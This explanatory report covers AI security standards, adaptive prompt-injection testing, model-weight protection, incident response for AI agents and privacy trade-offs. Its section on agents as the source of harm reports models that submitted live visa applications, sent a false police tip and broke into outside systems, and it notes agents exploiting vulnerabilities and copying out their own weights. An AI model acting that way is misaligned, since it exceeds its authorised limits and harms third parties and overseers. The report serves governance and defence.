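More effort doesn't always help the attacker much. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests defences with automatically generated attacks. Refining the attacks for 12 rounds instead of 2 raised their success rate by less than five percentage points. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, a defence that works outside the model. An attack designed to get around Progent did slightly worse than a standard one.

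| Test | Success of weaker attack | Success of stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% (known attacks) | 81% (attacks made for the model) |
| Nasr and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign | 2% (fixed list) | 96% (adaptive search) |
| Kurakin and colleagues, most robust model | 13% (150 tries) | 34% (largest budget) |
| *AutoDojo*, all tests | 26.0% (2 rounds) | 30.8% (12 rounds) |
| Progent | 4.2% (standard attack) | 2.6% (adaptive attack) |

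The Progent result fits the earlier advice to enforce an agent's limits with ordinary software. But it rests on one handmade attack, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong against weaker attacks.

Testers can also report what an attack costs. *SecPO* (2026) presents a way of training models to resist prompt injection and compares it with Meta-SecAlign on the same model, using 80 test cases and up to 800 tries for each. The attacker succeeded in 8.8% of cases against the new method and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The average successful attack cost $34.90 with the new method and $5.92 with Meta-SecAlign.

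Those averages leave out the attacks that failed. If each failure used all 800 tries at the same price per try, the attacker would have spent about $1,300 per success against SecPO and about $18 against Meta-SecAlign. SecPO then looks about 75 times as expensive to beat, rather than six times. The estimate is rough because 8.8% of 80 cases is only seven successes.

A standard could use these findings without requiring systems to resist every attack. It could instead require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, state what they knew about it and how much they spent, and report success rates after one attempt and after many. A hospital would learn much more from "no success after $10,000 of adaptive attacks" than from "passed adversarial testing".

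### Testing again after a change

A test result applies to the version that the tester attacked. If the triage vendor retrains its model every month, the 300 failed letters from January show little about the model in use in June. Even if the model stays the same, a new instruction, tool or source of documents can give an attacker a new opening.

ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again, but doesn't define "major". CEN-CENELEC's draft has a heading on "life cycle triggers", presumably the events after which a provider has to repeat its tests. ETSI (2026) has published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment, because it considers audits at a single point in time insufficient for systems that keep changing.

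Rerunning a set of sample messages after every update is a good way to catch a known weakness that has come back. But a fixed set is the kind of test that made Meta-SecAlign look safe, so the vendor would still need people or software to invent new attacks from time to time. This applies even if the model hasn't changed, because the attackers in the Google DeepMind experiment did better as the models behind them became more capable. A result from 2026 may therefore overstate how safe the same software is in 2028.

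### How an assurance case connects the evidence

No single test can show that the triage software is safe, so the hospital needs a way to combine several. An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and describes them as documents that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until its retirement. Security engineers also use assurance cases. The car standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires cybersecurity arguments, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025).

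The main claim can be absolute or relative. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests relative claims for cases in which nobody can put a number on safety itself. For the triage software, the main claim might be that patients are at least as safe as when nurses ranked them without it. Three smaller claims could support this:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
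| 1. In normal use, the software misses no more urgent patients than nurses do | A test on 20,000 past records | The records may contain few infants |
| 2. The software in use is the version tested, and nobody has tampered with it or its inputs | Signature checks, a second approval for edits to records, 300 failed attacks by letter | Up to 1% of such letters could still work |
| 3. If the ranking is wrong, a nurse still sees every patient within 15 minutes | Six months of waiting times | Nurses may hurry past patients whom the software ranks low |

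The second claim is about security, and the first applies to the software in use only if the second is true. If the third is true, a successful attack does less harm.

The doubts matter as much as the evidence. If nurses do rely on the ranking, one malicious letter could defeat both the second and third claims, and the hospital would have one protection instead of the two it thought it had. The hospital could check whether nurses rely on the ranking by giving them deliberately wrong rankings in an exercise. Certificates wouldn't reveal the problem, because each one could be accurate.

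*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example for a much more powerful system. One claim in the example is that the system's operator needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI offline. The argument divides those days among three activities, and a reviewer could object that it leaves out the delays between them.

An assurance case can still mislead, because the vendor usually writes it and wants a favorable conclusion. The vendor may list only the doubts it can answer, so the hospital should have someone other than the vendor look for others.

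### Do standards reduce harm?

The best-known evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies organisations for having five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, access control and defences against malware. For the ordinary certificate, the organisation fills in a questionnaire and an outside body reviews it. For the "Plus" version, a tester also examines the organisation's computers.

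The UK government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. This sounds decisive, but nobody assigned firms to the scheme at random, and firms that choose to get certified may already be more careful. Suppose that careful firms have a 1% chance of a break-in each year, that careless firms have a 5% chance, and that the certificate itself does nothing. If 80% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, the rates would be:

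- certified firms: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%
- other firms: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

Certified firms would have 57% fewer break-ins even though the certificate had no effect. Carefulness would have to matter even more to explain a gap of 92%. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would need to make more than 12 times as many claims as the careful ones. So the protections probably help, but differences in size, industry and insurance cover could explain part of the gap. Claims record a firm's insured losses, which may leave out harm to its customers.

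Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, took known flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet with common tools and judged whether the scheme's protections would stop each one. This avoided the problem of comparing different kinds of firm. The protections would have dealt with most of the flaws at least partly. This is evidence that the protections work if a firm uses them, but a certificate can't guarantee that it does.

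Research on ISO/IEC 27001 provides less evidence about harm, because much of it measures financial performance. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) found that certification had no significant effect on performance. *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that certified American companies became more profitable and productive. Neither result shows whether the companies had fewer break-ins. Counting break-ins could also mislead, because a firm with good monitoring notices more of them and could look worse than a firm that notices none.

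There is hardly any evidence on whether AI security standards reduce harm, because the standards are new or unfinished and Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The closest evidence is that recent models resist most of the prompt injection attacks that worked in the contest. Developers received the successful attacks on their own models, so the testing may well have helped. But no standard required the testing, and resisting old attacks in a simulation doesn't show that harm was prevented.

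Systems that are high-risk because of their use have to comply with Article 15 eight months before those in regulated products, so researchers could check whether serious incidents fall in that group first. They would need to start counting incidents before December 2027. The two groups also differ in many other ways, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

### Box-ticking, cost and delay

Critics of compliance worry that firms will do only what the assessor checks. AI makes this worse, because a developer can train a model on a published test until it passes. Nasr and colleagues found that defences blocking nearly all attacks in public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

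Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the method and keeping the attacks secret. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their contest but only 95 of the successful attacks, and they plan to add new contests every quarter. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* likewise argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. But a vendor that fails a secret test may find it hard to learn why or to challenge the result.

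Even an unimaginative checklist does some good if firms are neglecting basics such as passwords and updates.

Cost is a stronger objection for small firms. If an outside evaluation costs €40,000, a vendor with 500 hospital customers pays €80 per customer, while a vendor with five pays €8,000 per customer. Requiring such an evaluation after every major update could drive the smaller vendor out of the market or lead it to stop updating.

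Automated attacks are making part of the testing cheaper. At the prices in the SecPO experiment, trying 80 cases up to 800 times each would cost about $9,000, and a vendor could start with fewer. Small vendors that build on the same language model could share the cost of testing it and pay separately only for tests of what they added. A regulator could require outside assessment only for systems that can seriously hurt people, and let makers of low-risk systems, such as appointment reminders, declare their own compliance.

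Standards are also slow to develop. Work on ISO/IEC 27090 began in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and took four years. A few months before publication, ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090* complained about ISO's process, calling it a "sausage machine", but conceded that standardising anything in such a fast-moving field is extremely difficult. Part of the delay comes from getting many countries to agree, which also makes the result more widely acceptable.

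The process can go faster. ETSI turned its technical specification into a European standard in eight months. It had a British code to work from, and the standard's provisions are general enough to still apply when attacks change. For example, the rule that an AI system should have only the permissions it needs was good advice before agents could send money and is still good advice now. A list of attacks to test against goes out of date much sooner, so standards bodies could keep it in a separate document that a small group of experts updates every few months.

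## What do security frameworks offer when the model is stolen or acts on its own?

Most security standards protect an organisation's systems and secrets from outsiders. They work less well when someone steals the weights of a powerful model, because the people harmed may have no connection to the developer. They also work less well when an AI agent takes a harmful action that neither its operator nor an attacker asked for, because the danger then comes from the system that security staff were protecting.

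### When secrecy protects the public

If a competitor steals the triage model from the earlier examples, the vendor loses sales but patients are no worse off. Stealing a leading general-purpose model could be much more dangerous, because many of its safeguards are outside the weights. The developer's servers filter requests and keep logs, and its staff can close the account of someone who asks for help with a cyberattack. A thief who runs a copy on their own computers avoids all of this. They can also train the copy until it stops refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't recall it.

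*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report from a US research organisation, studied how to prevent such thefts. It focused on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive work that goes into a model. It cited estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that price, a thief with $1,000 could generate 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. RAND found that at least one leading model had already leaked, and possibly a second.

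Weights are also easier to guard than a model's other ingredients. Training data often come from public sources, and an engineer can remember a model's design. But the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees need to use the model but not to read its weights. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes and its developer blocks any unexplained outgoing traffic above 1 gigabyte a day. Copying the weights over the network would take 2,000 days, more than five years. The limit would not stop someone from carrying out the disks, so the developer also needs locks and guards.

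RAND considered only how to keep model weights confidential. It left out tampering with a model and misuse through ordinary customer accounts, so a developer could follow all of its advice and still sell access to a criminal.

### The five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and people from national security agencies. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably stop:

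| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The levels give developers and governments a common way to discuss security. When a developer claims to meet SL3, instead of just saying it takes security seriously, others know which attackers it says it can stop and can ask how.

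However, the levels are hard to verify. RAND's feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinions, and a developer can't easily find out whether it would withstand a state's most capable attacks. Even for SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says only that a system "could plausibly thwart" such attacks.

The safeguards needed for a level can also change. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Safeguards that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may no longer be enough for SL3. The paper proposes a national effort to reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements. It argues that AI data centres need their own standards, which can be updated and let researchers stay productive.

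A thief may not need the weights if they can learn how to make an equally good model. A later report from RAND defines five similar levels for protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques behind AI progress. These insights are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### What the EU code asks for and what developers disclose

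The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show compliance. Unlike a harmonised standard, it creates no presumption of conformity.

Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to setting a security goal that specifies which attackers their safeguards should stop. The goal has to cover insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. It also has to take into account how capable the company's models are and will become. The company then chooses safeguards to meet the goal. Those listed in the code include keeping a register of the devices that store model weights, encrypting the weights, restricting and monitoring access to them,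 and checking the backgrounds of staff. The code also treats a model that copies out its own weights as a kind of insider threat.

The code describes attackers instead of using RAND's numbered levels, but its minimum is roughly SL3. Above that minimum, the security it requires depends largely on which attackers the company says it expects. A company that doesn't expect a state to target it is required to build less protection, although states may be the attackers most interested in its models.

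Developers have said little publicly about which of RAND's levels they meet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs' levels were "not publicly stated anywhere" and guessed that most leading labs had just about finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. If that is right, most of them could not stop a state that badly wanted their weights.

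Some developers specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. When Anthropic introduced stricter security in May 2025, it said the measures should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. This is more useful than a general promise, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's claim. That may improve, since six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, committed to layers of controls and audits in a White House accord in September 2026, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

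### Why secrecy can't protect an open model

None of this applies once a developer lets anyone download a model. As RAND points out, there is no longer any value in guarding particular copies. The developer therefore has to judge before release whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it. After release, a safety case has to assume that attackers have the weights and can remove the model's refusals.

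Open models also reduce the value of keeping other models secret. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model is already available to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker one. Secrecy therefore helps only until someone publishes an equally capable model. That delay can be very useful if defenders use it, for example, to fix software flaws that the stolen model could have found.

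Integrity still matters for open models. A hospital that downloads one needs to know that nobody has altered its copy, so checking the publisher's signature is as useful as ever.

### When the agent is the source

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed none of the applications and said its systems had not been compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

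Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests. Most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data.

Later in October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published advice on handling such events, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It defines a control incident as a significant, uninstructed action by an agent that breaks the limits its operator set on the task or weakens human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

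The agencies contrast a control incident with a cybersecurity incident, which US law defines as an event that, without lawful authority, jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or that violates laws or security policies. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being instructed to.

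### Four events at the hospital

The definitions are easier to test on particular cases. The first three events in this table involve the hospital's AI agent and the last involves a chatbot for its staff:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A message with injected instructions makes the agent send out another patient's record | No | Yes |
| Unprompted, the agent uses an administrator's password it was never given to open records outside its task | Yes | Yes |
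| Unprompted, the agent makes a large payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Usually not |
| The chatbot repeats a letter from its training data to a nurse who may use the chatbot but not see that letter | Probably not | Arguably |

The agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed by the attacker, so such an action can't be the main cause of a control incident. The same applies to an agent whose model has a backdoor.

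In the second case, the agent is the source and the records are the target, so the hospital must handle both kinds of incident. It must change the password and find out what the agent saw, as after any break-in. It must also work out why the agent went beyond its task, because a new password won't prevent that from happening again.

The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain. But the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of acceptable-use policies, so a hospital whose policy bans payments by agents could reasonably record the third case as both kinds of incident. If the agent paid because of instructions hidden in an invoice, the event belongs with the first case. The bank statement would look the same either way, so the hospital can classify the payment only if its logs record what led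 to it.

The last case fits the two federal categories worst. The chatbot answered a question without taking any action outside its task, so this is hard to call a control incident. The letter did reach someone who had no right to see it, which is a loss of confidentiality even though nobody attacked anything. If the nurse had been allowed to see the letter, it would probably be neither kind of incident. There could still be a privacy problem, because the hospital may have had no right to train a model on the letter. A hospital that used only the federal categories might never record that problem.

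### Ten practices in five stages

The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. The practices draw on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and cite its outcomes by code.

| Stage | Practices | Matching functions in the Framework |
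|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors | Detect |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down undesired activity | Respond |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume | Recover |
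| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly | Part of Respond and Recover |

The first practice involves the most engineering. Developers should give agents instructions that state the limits of a task, run them on single-use infrastructure where possible, and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also be able to stop an agent quickly. The agencies ask developers to pay particular attention to any channel an agent could use to copy model weights, so the same restrictions help guard against both thieves and agents.

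### What carries over from ordinary security

Much of this list is standard security practice. Least privilege comes first, and it works even when nobody understands why an agent misbehaved. An agent that has no access to the hospital's bank account can't make a payment from it, whether it is following an attacker's instructions or acting on its own.

Security drills can also be used to prepare for AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises in which officials and companies practised responding to incidents that involve AI. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for working together. A hospital could run a smaller version in an afternoon by asking who would switch off its AI agent on a Sunday night and what would happen to the appointments it was handling.

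Logging matters even more than usual, because the logs determine how an incident is classified. According to Hoefer, the agencies want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did and find the root cause. The developer has to protect the logs from the agent itself, as well as from people, who usually edit logs to cover up their own actions.

### What doesn't carry over

The biggest change is that developers have to defend against their own products. The agencies tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A lab that follows this advice has to guard against an agent much as it would against an intruder, even while the agent works on a task the lab assigned.

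In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) compares agents to untrustworthy employees because they can use legitimate credentials and improvise. The comparison helps in deciding what an agent may access, but it is less helpful for deterrence, since the threat of dismissal or prosecution keeps many employees honest and has no obvious equivalent for an agent. A developer can also run thousands of copies of an agent, so one bad tendency can cause trouble in many places at once.

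Monitoring for rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose a lab's agents perform 10 million tasks a year and go seriously beyond their instructions in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless tasks will raise about 95 real alarms and 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, and the monitor still misses five cases. Ordinary security teams have the same problem, but they can often recognise an intruder by an unfamiliar login or address, whereas an agent that goes beyond its instructions is using its own authorised account.

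Recovery differs most, because the developer usually wants to keep using the model that caused the incident, and the model may be just as likely to do something similar again. The practices therefore call for stronger containment before agents resume. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a broader check that would require developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) on a frontier model. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make this documentation as rigorous as the safety cases for aircraft or nuclear power.

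### Gaps in incident management

NIST held a workshop on these problems in May 2026. Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained there, in *AI Incident Management*, that the workshop followed an instruction in the US government's AI Action Plan to add AI to existing incident response. More than 400 people took part. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report (IR) 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

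According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the areas that need work include:

- updating SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents;
- new resources to help model developers prepare;
- monitoring and collecting evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for.

NIST revised SP 800-61 only in 2025, but it already needs an update. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the guide covers cybersecurity incidents, in which an AI system can be the victim or target. Responding to an agent that files unwanted visa applications requires different guidance.

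Responsibility can be unclear even at a small hospital. If its AI appointment agent starts cancelling operations, the hospital can see the cancellations and the vendor can see the agent's instructions, but the company that trained the model may be the only one able to investigate the model itself. Unless their contracts specify who must hand over evidence and how fast, each could wait for another to act.

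Many organisations have not prepared for AI incidents. In a workshop talk summarised by NIST (2026), Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services said that organisations were deploying AI faster than they were updating their response plans. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observed in October that few organisations had extended their plans to AI incidents. Saul (2026) recommended listing every credential an AI system uses, mapping where its data go, writing down how it tends to fail, and deciding which parts can be isolated without stopping the service. The hospital could do all of this with its existing security staff.

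### Who finds out, and when?

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Under the practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, but the document is mainly addressed to the organisation that runs the agent. A company that an agent has hacked sees only its own logs and may not know that an AI system was involved, so it depends on a developer that has no duty to follow the practices.

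Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Reporting laws don't yet fill the gap:

| Law | Deadline | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Narrow definition of an incident |
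| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | 72 hours | Essentially the same definition |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | Unclear whether a break-in without serious harm counts |

Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in by an agent has clearly met the state laws' threshold. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet it. OpenAI did report the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

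Shorter reporting deadlines would help little when a company is slow to detect an incident. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic didn't detect it until late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so better monitoring would have made more difference than a 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery.

GovAI recommends making developers report near-misses as well, and the October practices include a voluntary way to do so. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, which makes it easier to tell whether a safeguard worked. For example, a lab might have two control incidents in a year, add a safeguard, and have one the next year. But a lab that averages two a year would have one or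 none about 41% of the time even if nothing had changed, so the drop is weak evidence that the safeguard helped. If near-misses fell from 60 to 30 over the same period, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. This comparison only works if staff keep reporting as readily as before, since less reporting would also lower the count.

Developers may have reason to be less than candid when they report incidents. Hoefer notes that engineers elsewhere can learn from a candid report what failed, but prosecutors and people suing the company can also learn what it knew and when. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give developers some legal protection for early and honest reports. A careless company could use a report to escape the consequences, but a legislature could limit this by protecting only the report's contents, so that a victim could still sue using evidence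 from other sources. GovAI also wants independent investigations of serious incidents and rules on which data developers must keep, which would make it harder for a company to leave out unflattering facts.

The October practices also ask developers to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents, and list severity scoring as an area for future work. One lab could therefore log 20 unwanted visa applications as a serious control incident while another dismissed the same behaviour as a failed test. Anyone comparing their records would think the second lab was safer.

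## Where do security, privacy and safety requirements conflict?

A safeguard against one harm can make another more likely. If a hospital keeps every message patients send to its appointment assistant, it can trace an attack more easily, but anyone who breaks in can steal more. Better engineering removes some of these conflicts, but others require someone to decide which harm matters more.

### Records

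ETSI requires system operators to log system and user actions so they can investigate incidents and fix weaknesses, but it sets no period for keeping the logs. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must then keep the logs for at least six months. But the GDPR lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and often gives people a right to have it erased.

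Deleting logs early limits what a thief can steal, but it can also destroy evidence. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 messages a day. A thief who copies the logs gets 30,000 messages if the hospital deletes them after 30 days, and about 180,000 if it keeps them for six months. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, but the company didn't notice until late September. A 30-day limit would have erased the record by then.

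### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing the company for training its models on their articles, wanted the conversations as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a legal right to erase, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

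The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't affect business customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never stores their prompts. The company called the order an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June, finding it permissible to infer that some users delete conversations because they may be infringing copyright, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported. Because some users might have been hiding infringement, people who had deleted conversations for other reasons, such as to keep an illness private, also lost the protection of deletion.

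The two sides eventually agreed to end the preservation duty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) allowed OpenAI to resume deleting most new logs from September 26, 2025. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to certain websites, wherever the users were.

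Maatman and colleagues say privacy compliance is the reason for the European exception. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it is legally required to keep, but the requirement must come from EU or member state law, so an order from a New York court doesn't clearly qualify.

The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. It later proposed to hand over only the conversations that matched certain search terms, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the judges relied on three safeguards: the sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited how the parties could use it. Stein also noted that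 users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily.

De-identifying the logs then caused another dispute. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Wang called the amount OpenAI had redacted "frankly mindboggling" and told it to redact less. Redacting more text protects users better, but it can also remove the passages that would show whether ChatGPT copied an article.

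In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before OpenAI added a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that the parties still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy. In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on November 2, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

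Stored conversations can also be valuable to a company's creditors. Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, stores every exchange with its users. EPIC's *AI Weekly* reports that the chat logs of 20 million users were included in a bankruptcy sale. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) covers the states' attempt to stop the sale.

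The hospital can reduce the conflict by splitting its records. It could keep a basic log for six months, with the time, the model version, the action taken and a random number in place of the patient's name. It could store message text separately and delete it after 30 days, pausing deletion only for messages connected to a suspected attack. Maatman and colleagues similarly recommend systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. Someone could still identify patients by matching the times in the log to the appointment book, and the hospital would lose the text of any attack it discovered more than 30 days later.

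### Monitoring conversations

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without alerting the police, and she had opened another, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. Survivors and the government of British Columbia are suing the company for negligence.

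The case is a strong argument for monitoring, and for deciding in advance when to call the police. But it doesn't show how many other banned users were harmless. Reporting every banned account could expose many people's fiction, dark jokes or private crises to the police.

Automated review can reduce how many conversations staff have to read. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which contain real plans for violence. A fast classifier catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000. If a slower, more careful model then checks the flagged conversations and passes on 90% of the real plans and 5% of the others, staff read about 58 conversations instead of 1,009, but the service misses roughly one more plan. Software still scans every conversation, and some users will object to that even if no person reads theirs.

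In aggregate review, staff see patterns across conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system discards groups that are too small and checks the descriptions for identifying information. An analyst might learn, without reading any user's messages, that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam.

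Aggregate counts can still expose someone. Suppose 21 hospital employees asked a chatbot about addiction treatment according to one report, and 20 according to another that leaves out the pharmacy. Anyone who reads both reports can work out that one person in the pharmacy asked, and the pharmacy may have only two employees. Adding random noise to the counts, as in differential privacy, makes this kind of subtraction unreliable. But aggregate review is a poor way to find a lone attacker, whose conversations may not resemble anyone else's, so a developer that wants to prevent violence by individuals has to be able to look at specific conversations.

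Developers use a mix of approaches. OpenAI's 30-day deletion policy exempts data it must keep for legal or security reasons, while its zero-retention service leaves it no data to review later. How many user conversations people review is disputed. In September 2026, two users proposed a class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

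ETSI's standard requires telling users how their data will be used, including whether employees or partners review it. A standard could go further by requiring a written threshold for human review, a log of which reviewers opened which conversations, and quick deletion of conversations flagged by mistake.

### Publishing weaknesses

Outsiders can judge a vendor's security claims better if the vendor publishes its test results. But attackers can copy a successful attack if it is described in full. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge case faced a similar problem. She ordered the release of the shooter's chat logs on December 8, 2026, but not the conversations about making explosives and other weapons.

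ETSI recommends that developers share their test findings with operators, but doesn't ask them to publish those findings. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell users. The hospital would therefore have to warn everyone who uses its assistant about prompt injection, possibly including an attacker. It could explain that a malicious message might change an appointment, and advise patients to check their bookings, without giving the wording of a working attack.

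Coordinated disclosure, which worked for EchoLeak, is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. The researcher reports the flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on a publication date, often about 90 days after the report. The vendor gets time to prepare a fix, and the deadline discourages it from ignoring the flaw.

Waiting is still risky, because attackers may find the same flaw. If they have a 2% chance of doing so each week, the chance that they find it within 13 weeks is:

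1 − 0.98^13 ≈ 0.23

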